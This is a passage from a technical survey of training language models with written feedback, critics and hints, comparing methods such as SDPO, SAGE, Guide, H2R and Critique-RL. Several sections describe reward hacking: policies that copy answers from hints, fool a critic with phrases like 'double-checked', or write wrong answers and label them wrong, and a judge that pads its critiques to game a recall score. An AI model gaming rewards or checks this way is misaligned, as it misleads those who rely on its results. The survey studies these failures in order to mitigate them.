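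The feedback can include a correct attempt from the same group if there is one. Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using Qwen3-8B. SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and needed a quarter as many generated solutions to match GRPO's final score. Training used a random half of each problem's software tests, and the final score used all the tests for the same problems. The experiment therefore compares how well the two methods learn a given set of problems and gives little evidence about how they would do on new ones.

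Two ablations help explain the gain. In the first, averaging SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that every token got the same value, still beat GRPO, but by less than the full method did, so both the feedback and the separate token signals contributed. In the second, after 60 training steps, error messages alone gave 39.9%, a correct attempt alone gave 42.6%, and the two together gave 48.3%. Error messages were therefore most useful alongside a correct attempt, which a group of all-wrong attempts cannot provide.

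SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. It only slightly outperformed GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also showed no clear advantage when Li and colleagues compared the two methods using GPT-4o's critiques of mathematics. SDPO scored 38.8% against GRPO's 39.6% with one model and 61.5% against 61.2% with the other. Li and colleagues suspect that training a model to match one that has read the feedback removes expressions of doubt and self-correction that help with hard problems.

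There is also a theoretical objection. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) proved that an SDPO-style update can lower the average reward even when the teacher (the model with feedback) is better than the student (the model without it). The invented numbers below illustrate their proof, which uses three possible responses.

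| | Excellent (reward 1) | Mediocre (reward 0.5) | Bad (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.35 |
| Teacher | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.51 |
| Student after a small SDPO-style step | 13.6% | 39.1% | 47.3% | 0.33 |
| Student after a small step of their method | 14.0% | 45.1% | 40.9% | 0.37 |

The SDPO-style step takes the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's for each response, raises it to a small power (here 0.1), and multiplies the student's probability by the result. It then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The teacher almost never gives the mediocre response, so that response loses probability fastest, and much of the lost probability goes to the bad response. Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, instead trains the student to make the teacher's choices probable, which moves each probability directly towards the teacher's.

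In this example the loss is temporary, because with enough steps towards a fixed teacher the student would reach 0.51. But SDPO's teacher usually changes during training, and a real run may stop well before the student matches it. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments on four sciences, DistIL generally did better than SDPO and trained more steadily. In biology, the share of problems that SDPO solved in at least one of 16 attempts fell markedly after about 100 steps.

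### Feedback in place of a reward

All the methods so far use a numerical reward or a comparison of probabilities. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, instead make the feedback part of the prompt. They collect responses and written feedback on them, then train the model to reproduce each response when given the problem and the feedback on that response. To get a good answer, the user asks for a response that would earn praise, such as "accurate and clear". They call the trained model a feedback-conditional policy.

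The method relies on Bayes' rule:

P(response given problem and feedback) ∝ P(response given problem) × P(feedback given problem and response).

Suppose the small model gives the right answer, 77, a quarter of the time, and the critic writes "correct and clear" for 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the model learned this relation exactly, asking for a "correct and clear" response would produce 77 with probability 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.0375), or about 86%. In a second stage, the model is asked for responses that would earn praise, the critic comments on them, and training continues on the new pairs of responses and comments.

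On five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Base improved from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage of training and to 38.7% after the second. GRPO, which used numerical scores from the same critic, GPT-5-nano, reached 38.4%. The model had learned what the feedback meant, because its accuracy on MATH-500 was 68.5% when it was asked for answers that would earn praise and 17.1% when it was asked for answers that would earn harsh criticism.

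Written feedback can therefore replace a reward in training, but here it did no better than one. Luo and colleagues also still used correctness to choose a right and a wrong response to each problem for the first stage, and numerical scores to pick out the positive comments. In the second stage, when the requested praise mentioned conciseness, responses kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so they had to remove comments about length.

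### Training the model to judge solutions

*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy to write the critiques. In 20% of the training examples, the policy reads a programming problem and a proposed solution, reasons about them, and outputs a verdict of true or false. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the result of the software tests. The other 80% are ordinary programming problems.

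Replacing a fifth of the data in this way raised the average over several programming benchmarks from 45.7% to 47.2% for Qwen3-4B, and from 49.8% to 51.5% for Qwen3-8B. On four kinds of logic puzzle not used in training, the smaller model improved from 48.8% to 52.8%. Converting half of the data raised its programming average only to 46.2%. When all of the data was converted, the model got no practice in writing solutions, and the average fell to 44.5%, below ordinary reinforcement learning.

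This approach needs no outside critic during training, and a program can check its reward. But the reward depends only on the verdict, so a critique that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason still gets the full reward, just as a lucky answer does in mathematics. The training also did not produce a reliable judge of finished work. Ruan and colleagues had the smaller model write ten solutions to each problem and judge each one 64 times, but choosing the solution with the most favourable verdicts did not improve accuracy. They conclude that practice in judging makes the model reason more carefully before it answers.

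### Whether a weaker model can be the critic

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a critic need not be able to solve the problem. It may be enough for the critic to notice a missing condition or suggest checking a special case, and the stronger model can work out the rest of the solution. This matters because if critiques had to come from a stronger model, they could not help train the strongest one.

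They first tested this without any training. On 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B solved 71.7% in one attempt and 75.0% after revising its answers in response to critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40.0% itself. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 61.6% to 72.1%. They did not test revision without a critique, so some of these gains may come from the second attempt.

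Misleading critiques can eliminate the benefit of critiquing. Jin and colleagues selected critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, then reused them on other attempts at the same problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, at least one of 16 attempts was correct for 83.8% of questions without critiques, 90.4% with ordinary critiques and 83.3% with misleading ones. On IFEval, misleading critiques reduced the gain but didn't eliminate it.

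Their training method therefore filters the critiques. The strong model answers, the weak model critiques the answer, and the strong model revises it. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. It then trains the strong model with the same token-by-token comparison as SDPO. The IFEval score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, a convincing improvement in instruction following. On 121 science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but it varied between passes through the data and ended at 39.3%, losing most of the gain.

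Li and colleagues measured what happens when other methods use weaker critics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which reached 61.2% with GRPO and no critic.

| Critic | SDPO | Predicting critiques | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| The policy before training | 60.1% | 59.7% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.8% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

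With the weakest critic, three of the four methods did worse than GRPO alone, and MulFeRL only matched it. Li and colleagues developed MulFeRL themselves, so its lead needs outside confirmation. Like Jin and colleagues' filter, MulFeRL has a safeguard. When every first attempt at a problem fails, it updates the policy only if a checker confirms that a critique has led to correct answers. Both safeguards require a way to recognise a correct answer, and the open-ended tasks where developers most need a critic don't have one.

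## The case for giving hints on hard problems

If the small model fails all eight attempts at the prime sum, the checker correctly gives it eight zeros. Supporters of hints accept this reward and think the only trouble is that the policy never solves the problem. They keep the reward unchanged and use hints to make the problem easy enough that the policy sometimes solves it.

Suppose the policy solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 25% of the time with a hint. By the formula for mixed groups, the hint raises the chance that a group of eight is mixed from 8% to 90%. Without the hint, the policy would need about 230 rollouts to reach 90%. A hint can also reveal too much. At a success rate of 99%, nearly every group is all-correct, and the chance of a mixed group falls back to 8%. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, therefore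 aim for hints that bring the success rate close to 50%, where a mixed group is most likely.

Hints can greatly raise the success rate on hard problems. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) showed the policy increasingly long openings of a reference solution to hard problems from a standard mathematics collection. The policy succeeded 9.1% of the time with no opening and 79.0% of the time with the longest.

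### What a hint contains and who writes it

For the prime sum, the three main kinds of hint might look like this.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Opening of a solution | "The number 1 is not a prime, so the list begins 2, 3, 5" |
| Sub-result | "The primes below 10 add up to 17" |
| Abstract strategy | "Check every number on your list against the definition of a prime" |

Openings are the simplest hints to produce, because they need only a reference solution and a place to cut it. *GHPO* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) adds the first quarter of the solution to the problem, then half, then three quarters if the policy keeps failing. *POPE* (2026) uses openings of human-written and other trusted solutions, but never trains the policy to reproduce them. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes its openings from correct solutions that the starting model found during earlier sampling, which reuses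 the computation that went into finding them.

When an exam question has several parts, the sub-results are natural hints. *H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) trains a policy on the last part of such questions and gives it solutions to the earlier parts.

Hints that give an abstract strategy can come from a stronger model, the policy itself, or a separate hint writer. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes Guide, a method in which GPT-4o turns reference solutions into the kind of advice a tutor might give. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes NuRL, in which the policy sees the correct answer, explains why it is correct, and then condenses the explanation into the main idea needed. In SAGE, the method of Liao and colleagues, the policy turns a reference solution into a short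 plan. Self-written hints remove the need for a stronger model, but they still require a trusted answer or solution. Xia and colleagues use a separate hint writer and judge its hints by whether success with them carries over to the problem without a hint.

Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of hint and found that accuracy after training fell as the hints revealed more. Abstract strategies worked best, followed by the first quarter of the solution steps, a full explanation, and the answer itself. The policy often learned to copy the answer, which earned the full reward in training but was useless in tests. The hint made this reward hacking possible even though the checker was accurate.

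Evidence is mixed on whether a policy should learn from its own hints or a stronger model's. In NuRL, a small Llama model averaged 39.3% with hints from OpenAI's o4-mini and 37.5% with hints it wrote itself. In SAGE, Liao and colleagues found that the policy's own hints worked better than a stronger model's. The results may differ because NuRL's policy wrote its hints once, before the hint stage, whereas SAGE's policy rewrote them throughout training. Replacing SAGE's fresh hints with one fixed set lowered the score by about 2.9 points. Choosing at random from ten fixed hints per problem recovered 0.9 points, so most of the benefit of fresh hints came from their fit to the current policy and not from variety alone.

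### When to give one

A training program can give hints on every problem, on a schedule, or only when every attempt in a group made without hints has failed. Giving them on every problem does harm, because the policy gets no practice at starting a problem alone. In Nath and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary GRPO averaged 49.3%. Guide reached 51.0% with hints only after all-wrong groups and 50.5% with hints on problems solved less than a quarter of the time, but only 41.0% with hints on every problem, little better than the 38.4% before training.

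Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern, and also found that it helps to introduce hints late. They trained with GRPO until progress stopped, then added hints for problems where every answer in a group was still wrong.

| Hints for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| On every problem, from the start | 53.4% | 24.8% |
| On every problem, after GRPO levels off | 53.1% | 26.6% |
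| After all-wrong groups, from the start | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| After all-wrong groups, once GRPO levels off | 58.0% | 28.3% |

Only the last arrangement beat GRPO. Early in training, every answer in a group may be marked wrong even on an easy problem, because the policy may still be learning how to format its answers. Liu and colleagues therefore give no hints for the first 20 steps.

Schedules reduce the hints gradually, and at least one very large model has used them. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that handles text, images, video and audio. In its reinforcement learning, the hint was the opening of a recorded reasoning trace, and the share of the trace that the policy saw was

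share = initial share × e^(−γ × t × s),

where t is the training step, γ sets the speed of decay, and s is the model's pass@k on that problem before reinforcement learning. With an initial share of 50% and γ = 0.01 (both invented), a problem with s = 0.5 would have 18% of its trace showing at step 200, and one with s = 0.1 would have 41%. Hints therefore last longer on harder problems. But if s = 0, the exponent is always zero and the formula never withdraws the hint, even though these are the problems where the policy most needs to learn to do without one. Baidu gives no comparison with and without hints, so ERNIE 5.0 shows that the technique is practical at that scale but not how much it contributes.

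Reducing hints on a schedule based only on training time can fail. *ADHint* (2025) reports a run in which the hints shrank over time regardless of each problem's difficulty. Late in training, the policy's outputs became increasingly random and performance collapsed. *LANG* (2026), which trains models to reason in several languages, instead reduces hints according to the difficulty of the language.

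### Which prompt the update should use

When a hinted rollout succeeds, training can make it more probable as a response to the problem with the hint, as SAGE does, or to the problem without it, as Guide does.

Let x be the problem, h the hint and yₜ the token at position t. A is the rollout's advantage, π is the policy being updated, and π_old is the version that wrote the rollout. Leaving out the KL penalty, the two methods maximise averages of these quantities:

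SAGE: A × Σ log π(yₜ | x, h, earlier tokens)

Guide: A × π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_old(yₜ | x, h, earlier tokens)

Suppose the small model starts its list of primes with 2 with probability 0.35 on the plain problem and 0.85 when given a hint, and a hinted rollout that starts with 2 ends in the correct answer. SAGE makes the 2 more probable when the hint is present. Guide makes it more probable on the plain problem, with a weight of 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41. A token whose probability the hint doesn't change has a weight of 1 at the first update.

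SAGE's choice keeps training simple, because the policy learns from responses to the same prompt that produced them, but the policy may get better at using hints without getting better at the plain problem. *Reuse your FLOPs* reports that improvement spreads from hinted to plain problems, which it calls back-generalization. However, *Teach to Learn* (2026) found that the signal recovered with hints can favour solving with hints. In Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues' experiments, methods that update on the hinted prompt did worse than ordinary GRPO with 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter models. Model size alone can't explain this, since SAGE gained most with a 3-billion-parameter model. SAGE's short plans may transfer better than long openings.

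Guide directly optimizes performance on the problem without the hint, but its correction can remove much of the signal that the hint provided. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p without the hint and q with it. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, who use the same ratio as Guide, prove that if the ratio is computed for whole responses, its average is p/q for correct rollouts and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for wrong ones. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.50, correct rollouts have an average weight of 0.02 and wrong ones 1.98. They consider this an advantage because a solution copied from a generous hint gets almost no weight, while one the policy could nearly have written without the hint keeps most of its weight.

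The difficulty is that an exact correction can only recover the update that the plain problem would have given with unlimited sampling, and that update shrinks with p. Nath and colleagues' own theorem has the same consequence. To a first approximation, the extra improvement from hints on a problem is proportional to

p × (1 − p)^k × (average advantage of the hinted rollouts),

where k is the number of plain attempts. With k = 8 and a constant advantage, the improvement is greatest when the policy already solves the problem about one time in nine. At p = 0.01 it is about a fifth as large, and at p = 0 it is zero. In theory, then, exact correction helps most with problems on the edge of the policy's ability and cannot teach it a solution that it would never write.

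In practice, Guide weights each token by its own ratio. This preserves much more of the signal than multiplying the ratios across a whole response, which produces tiny weights. It corrects only part of the mismatch, because each token still follows tokens that the policy wrote with the hint. Nath and colleagues also had to remove clipping, which normally limits how far these ratios can move an update. With clipping, training diverged after about 50 steps, which they attribute to the many hinted tokens with ratios far below 1.

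When Liao and colleagues tested a version of SAGE that kept the hinted rollouts but updated the policy on the plain problem, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. This is weaker evidence against Guide than it seems, because their version did not divide by each token's probability given the hint. Nath and colleagues also found training unstable without that division. Both results count more against deleting the hint without correction, as *Beacon* (2026) does for image problems, than against a corrected update. The best evidence for the corrected update comes from Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, whose method beat GRPO by 3.9 points on average with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and still improved on GRPO with the smaller models.

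A rollout's advantage also depends on which rollouts it is grouped with. Guide compares hinted rollouts with the unhinted failures that triggered the hint. If eight unhinted attempts fail and four of eight hinted ones succeed, the mean reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. SAGE would compare the eight hinted rollouts only with each other, giving each success +1 and each failure −1. *ADHint* warns that in a mixed group the hinted rollouts dominate the advantages, and the policy learns to imitate the hint instead of exploring with it.

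### Gains over GRPO

The table gives average accuracy after training, tested without hints. Each method used its own set of tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The NuRL figures are for hints the model wrote itself.

| Method | Starting model | Training problems | GRPO | With hints | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 93,700 | 49.3% | 51.0% | 1.7 |
| Guide | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, longer context | 93,700 | 49.3% | 49.6% | 0.3 |
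| Guide | 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, longer context | 93,700 | 52.9% | 56.3% | 3.4 |
| SAGE | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15,000 | 21.9% | 23.9% | 2.0 |
| SAGE | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15,000 | 41.1% | 42.3% | 1.2 |
| SAGE | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15,000 | 68.7% | 70.0% | 1.3 |
| NuRL | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8,300 | 35.9% | 37.5% | 1.6 |
| NuRL | OctoThinker-3B | 8,300 | 42.6% | 44.4% | 1.8 |
| NuRL | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 8,300 | 79.3% | 80.1% | 0.8 |
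| GHPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,890 | 39.8% | 44.2% | 4.4 |
| GHPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 18,300 | 40.9% | 44.2% | 3.3 |
| GHPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18,300 | 47.3% | 50.8% | 3.5 |

Hints helped in every comparison, but small tests inflate some of the larger gains. More than half of Guide's 3.4 points with the largest model come from AIME 2024. If every problem counts equally, Guide's three gains are 1.1, 1.3 and 1.9 points. About 3 of GHPO's 4.4 points come from AMC 2023 and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The typical gain seems to be one to three points.

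Extra sampling does not explain NuRL's results. GRPO sampled 16 rollouts for each problem, while NuRL sampled eight and added another eight only when the first eight all failed. GHPO scored 44.2%, compared with 42.2% for a version that always gave the first half of the solution on the difficult problems. This supports adjusting the length of the opening to the policy's needs.

The gains are modest partly because strong models have few training problems that they can't solve without hints. Liao and colleagues counted the problems that the policy never answered correctly during the run, so it learned nothing from them. With GRPO, these made up 40.2% of the set for the Llama model (the weakest of the three), 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B. SAGE, which adds hints, reduced the shares to 30.0%, 8.2% and 1.0%.

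The benefit of hints was clearer when Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a harder set of 4,500 problems, none of which had produced a correct rollout before. With 32 rollouts per problem and no hints, accuracy improved slightly and then declined, apparently because the policy overfitted the few problems it could solve. Every kind of hint they tried led to better results, and accuracy kept rising with SAGE's fresh hints.

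### Whether hints extend what a model can solve

A model can become more accurate on a single attempt without becoming able to solve new problems. Nath and colleagues studied Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters during ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the newly solved problems were ones that the starting model could already solve in at least one of 16 attempts, so training mainly made those successes more reliable. If hints teach the model something new, pass@k (the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts) should rise even when k is large.

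Guide raised average pass@16 on the smaller model from 67.1% to 70.2%. Most of this gain came from AIME 2025, where the policy solved 14 of the 30 problems instead of 9. When every problem is weighted equally, pass@16 rose from 81.4% to 83.3%, and in the two runs with a longer context it rose by less than one point. The main results for SAGE and GHPO measure single attempts, so they don't show whether hints raise pass@16.

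Chen and colleagues also measured pass@1024, the share of problems the Llama model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. On MATH-500 it was already 96.4% before training, and neither GRPO nor NuRL raised it. On Date Understanding, a test of reasoning about calendar dates, NuRL raised it from 85.4% to 94.0%. On GPQA Diamond, NuRL raised it from 67.2% to 69.7%, or about five questions, while GRPO ended slightly below the starting model. With hints from o4-mini, NuRL reached 95.2%.

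That last result is hard to interpret because GPQA questions have four options, and random guessing would almost certainly hit the right one within 1,024 attempts. A starting score of 67.2% means that the model never chose the correct option on about a third of the questions. Training with hints may have taught it more science, or may only have made its choices more varied. The clearest evidence of learning would be higher pass@k on problems whose answers are hard to guess, but improvements on those problems have so far been small.

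### Joining hints to the reward

All these methods base the reward on the final answer alone. H2R (Hierarchical Hint-based Reward), by Tu and colleagues, also scores the reasoning. They developed it on HiMath, a set of 151 exam questions. Each question defines an unfamiliar concept and then has three parts of increasing difficulty, the last of which is usually a proof.

In one example, consecutive points in a sequence on an 8-by-8 grid must differ by 3 in one coordinate and 4 in the other. The second question considers sequences that alternate between the four outer columns and the four middle ones. The third asks for a proof that no sequence under the 3-and-4 rule can contain all 64 points, and the proof can use this alternating pattern. During training, the policy attempts the third question with solutions to the first two in its prompt, taken either from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model,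 or from the official answers.

A judge, also o3-mini, compares each attempt with the official solution. It decides whether the attempt is correct and gives the reasoning a process score P from 1 to 5. The reward is

correct: 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, P/4)

wrong: 0.

A correct proof with a process score of 3 therefore earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. With a process score of 1 it earns 0.7, and with a 4 or 5 it earns the full 1.0.

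Tu and colleagues give wrong answers zero reward, a rule they call a hard gate. They added it because the third question usually states the conclusion, so a policy could copy the conclusion and put plausible but invalid steps before it. Without the gate, such a response would earn some reward for its fluent reasoning. They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the official solutions as hints.

| Reward for a wrong answer | Accuracy | Wrong responses with a process score of 3 or more |
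|---|---|---|
| None (hard gate) | 45.7% | 0% |
| Reduced (soft gate) | 41.3% | 18.7% |
| Full credit for the process score (no gate) | 39.1% | 34.2% |

The small group size may have made the gate more important. Tu and colleagues sampled only two rollouts per problem, and when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, any two unequal rewards become +1 and −1. Without the gate, two failed proofs with process scores of 3 and 2 would earn 0.3 and 0.2, and the higher-scoring one would get the same advantage as a sound proof paired with a failed one. With the gate, both earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. The same normalization can penalize a correct proof. Two correct proofs with process scores of 3 and 4 earn 0.9 and 1.0, so the update makes the first one less probable.

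Tao and colleagues found with HERO that ranking wrong answers by a learned score improved accuracy. Their groups were larger and their problems had short answers to compare, so both results may be right. The gate's advantage is also only three of the 46 test problems, which is too few to settle the matter.

The evidence that the hints themselves matter is stronger. Tu and colleagues trained three models under several conditions and tested them on HiMath without hints.

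| Hints during training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 11.7% | 19.6% | 32.9% |
| Solutions from a different problem | 10.9% | 21.7% | 32.6% |
| Official solutions, in reverse order and without labels | 15.2% | 26.1% | 41.3% |
| Solutions by o3-mini | 19.6% | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| Official solutions | 21.7% | 41.3% | 52.2% |

Irrelevant hints gave no consistent improvement, even though those runs used the same process score and gate. So the new reward alone seems to contribute little, and most of the gain comes from relevant sub-results in a useful order. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the solution to the second question, which is closer to the goal, raised accuracy from 30.4% to 37.0%, while the solution to the first raised it only to 32.6%.

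These gains are much larger than those of Guide, SAGE or NuRL, but they come from 105 training problems and 46 test problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with o3-mini's hints, the gain over GRPO was 15.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 26.1. Training the same model to imitate worked solutions reached 32.6%, one test problem behind H2R. On MATH-500, which is outside HiMath, H2R scored 84.5%, compared with 77.1% for imitation and 77.8% for GRPO, so its training seems to have taught more than the exam's style.

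H2R also scored higher than SAGE, but the comparison is uneven. The SAGE models trained on general mathematics problems and had no practice with HiMath's format. Tu and colleagues say SAGE's training set had about 220,000 problems, whereas Liao and colleagues report using 15,000 drawn from a collection of that size. The two groups' test conditions also differed. Before further training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 52.1% on AIME 2024 in Liao and colleagues' tests and 22.1% in Tu and colleagues', which limited responses to 2,048 tokens.

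The results depend most on o3-mini, which wrote the practical version of the hints, scored the reasoning and decided which proofs were correct, both in training and in the tests. Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge the same test responses again. Both were slightly stricter but ranked the conditions in the same order. Two of the paper's three authors also marked 20 randomly chosen responses without knowing the condition or o3-mini's verdict, and they agreed with o3-mini on 19. These checks make it unlikely that lenient judging produced the whole gain. However, o3-mini's verdict is still a less reliable test of correctness than comparison with a known number, and an invalid proof that it accepts during training earns a reward of at least 0.7.

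## Whether critics and judges can be gamed in turn

Any method that lets a language model's judgement set the reward, as H2R does, can reward that model's mistakes, however detailed the judgement is. The size of the risk depends on how the training program uses the feedback. The policy can read a critique and write a refinement, which a checker then scores, or the program can turn the critique, or a grade that comes with it, into the reward.

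### Feedback as text and feedback as a score

Suppose all eight attempts at the prime sum are wrong, and one of them ends with "double-checked". A critic that relies on that phrase instead of checking the work will mark the attempt correct.

If the policy only reads the critique before refining its answer, it keeps its answer of 78 and the checker gives it 0. The policy loses a chance to correct its mistake, but the phrase is not rewarded. If the critic's verdict is the reward, the group has one reward of 1 and seven of 0. The attempt with the reward of 1 then has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and every token in it becomes more probable, including "double-checked". The next groups contain more attempts with the phrase, so a rare mistake by the critic leads the policy to use the phrase often.

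Even when critiques are used only as text, misleading ones can make a policy abandon right answers, as Jin and colleagues found, and a checker with a loophole will reward refinements that exploit it. But the policy then gains nothing by fooling the critic. Some methods, such as Critique-GRPO, also take the reward from the critic's verdict, so fooling the critic can raise the reward. Avoiding numerical rewards isn't enough either, because feedback-conditional policies learn to produce whatever the critic praises, and praise for conciseness made their answers shorter.

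### Rewarding a critic for good refinements

Critics also need training, and the rewards used to train them can fail. An obvious choice is to reward the critic when the answer revised after its critique is correct. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this on school mathematics with a critic built from Qwen2.5-3B. A second model, the actor, wrote and revised the answers and was kept fixed.

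The critic became too cautious. It led the actor to change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it hardly got better at helping the actor correct wrong answers. Rewarding the change in correctness between the two attempts had the same effect. This is expected in theory, because the first answer's score is already set when the critic writes, so subtracting it cannot change which critique is best.

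A third reward gave 1.0 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer, and 0 whenever the refinement was wrong. This made the critic too aggressive, so the actor fixed more wrong answers but still changed right answers to wrong ones.

An invented example shows why the rewards encourage opposite behavior. Suppose the actor is right 66% of the time. One critic approves every answer. Another objects to every answer, leading the actor to fix 30% of its wrong answers and spoil 30% of its right ones.

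| Critic | Final accuracy | Average reward for a correct refinement | Average reward under the third scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 66% | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Objects to everything | 56% | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Each reward favours a different critic, and neither critic can tell right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, under all three rewards, the real critics got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind.

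Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic's reward is 1 if its verdict on the actor's answer agrees with the checker, and 0 otherwise. In the second, the critic receives 1 for a correct refinement plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the first-stage critic. The table gives the actor's accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards the critic based only on the refinement.

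| Test | No critic | CTRL | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| AQuA (multiple choice) | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% |

On MATH, the critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for CTRL. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, leaving out the first stage, in which the critic learns to judge, lowered the actor's accuracy by 1.0 point on MATH and 2.8 points on AQuA, so that stage helps modestly. The actor never trained against the critic, so the results show how useful the critic is but not whether a policy could learn to fool it.

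### Estimating what a critique is worth

A correct verdict is weak evidence that the critique behind it is sound, because guessing between "right" and "wrong" succeeds half the time. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the same policy write both an attempt and a critique of it, called a second-order rollout. They use refinements to distinguish sound critiques from lucky ones.

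A critique earns 0.7 for a correct verdict. The policy then reads the critique and revises the attempt n times, and k of the revisions are correct. The critique earns a bonus of 0.7 × k/n if it called the attempt wrong, or 0.1 × k/n if it called the attempt right. With n = 8, three critiques of an attempt that answered 78 might earn these rewards:

| Critique | Correct revisions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
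| "Wrong: 1 is not a prime" | 6 of 8 | 0.7 + 0.7 × 6/8 = 1.23 |
| "Wrong: 9 is missing from the list" | 1 of 8 | 0.7 + 0.7 × 1/8 = 0.79 |
| "Correct" | 0 of 8 | 0 |

Without the bonus, the first two critiques would earn the same reward, although the second gives bad advice.

Yang, Wang and colleagues sampled only one revision per critique (n = 1) to save computation. If two critiques lead to correct revisions 75% and 12.5% of the time, a single revision of each ranks them correctly 66% of the time, ties them 31% of the time and reverses them 3% of the time. Training with this noisy signal still improved both answers and verdicts for Qwen2.5-7B.

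The bonus can also reward false alarms. Suppose an attempt correctly answers 77, the critic calls it wrong, and seven of eight revisions keep 77. The false critique scores 0.7 × 7/8, or 0.61. A critique that approves the attempt, with all eight revisions correct, scores 0.80. The bonus cuts the penalty for a false alarm from 0.7 to 0.19, so an unsure critic will often score higher by objecting.

Yang, Wang and colleagues found a more serious exploit when they trained a model only on critiques of answers it had just generated. The model began to write wrong answers, which is easy, and to label every answer wrong, which made its critiques correct. They call this reward hacking, but training updated the model only on the critiques. Nothing directly rewarded the wrong answers, and the model may have drifted into them.

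Critiquing a fixed set of answers largely avoided the problem. So did training on answers and critiques together, because a correct answer then earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Joint training averaged 59.3% on five mathematics tests, compared with 56.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. This method also needed a balance of right and wrong attempts to critique. Wrong attempts outnumbered right ones, and keeping one of each per problem raised verdict accuracy from 74.9% to 78.6%.

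### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

A generative reward model is a judge that writes a critique of two responses and then names the better one. Training usually rewards it only for naming the response that people preferred, and a random guess is right half the time.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such critiques with human critiques of the same responses. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the preferred response, its critique failed to match the human one 26% of the time. The rate was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. These rates are approximate because a language model made the comparisons.

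Wang, Wang and colleagues then rewarded a judge for matching human critiques. They had marked 49 critiques by hand as sound or flawed. GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched their labels only 49% of the time when it was asked directly whether each critique was sound, but 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those in a human critique.

Wang, Wang and colleagues first measured matching by recall, the share of the person's points that the judge also makes. If a person makes two points, a judge that makes 20, including those two, has perfect recall. The judge learned to make too many points, which raised its reward and lowered its benchmark scores. They then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's points that match. In the example, the judge's 20 points have a precision of 0.1, so the F1 score is 0.18.

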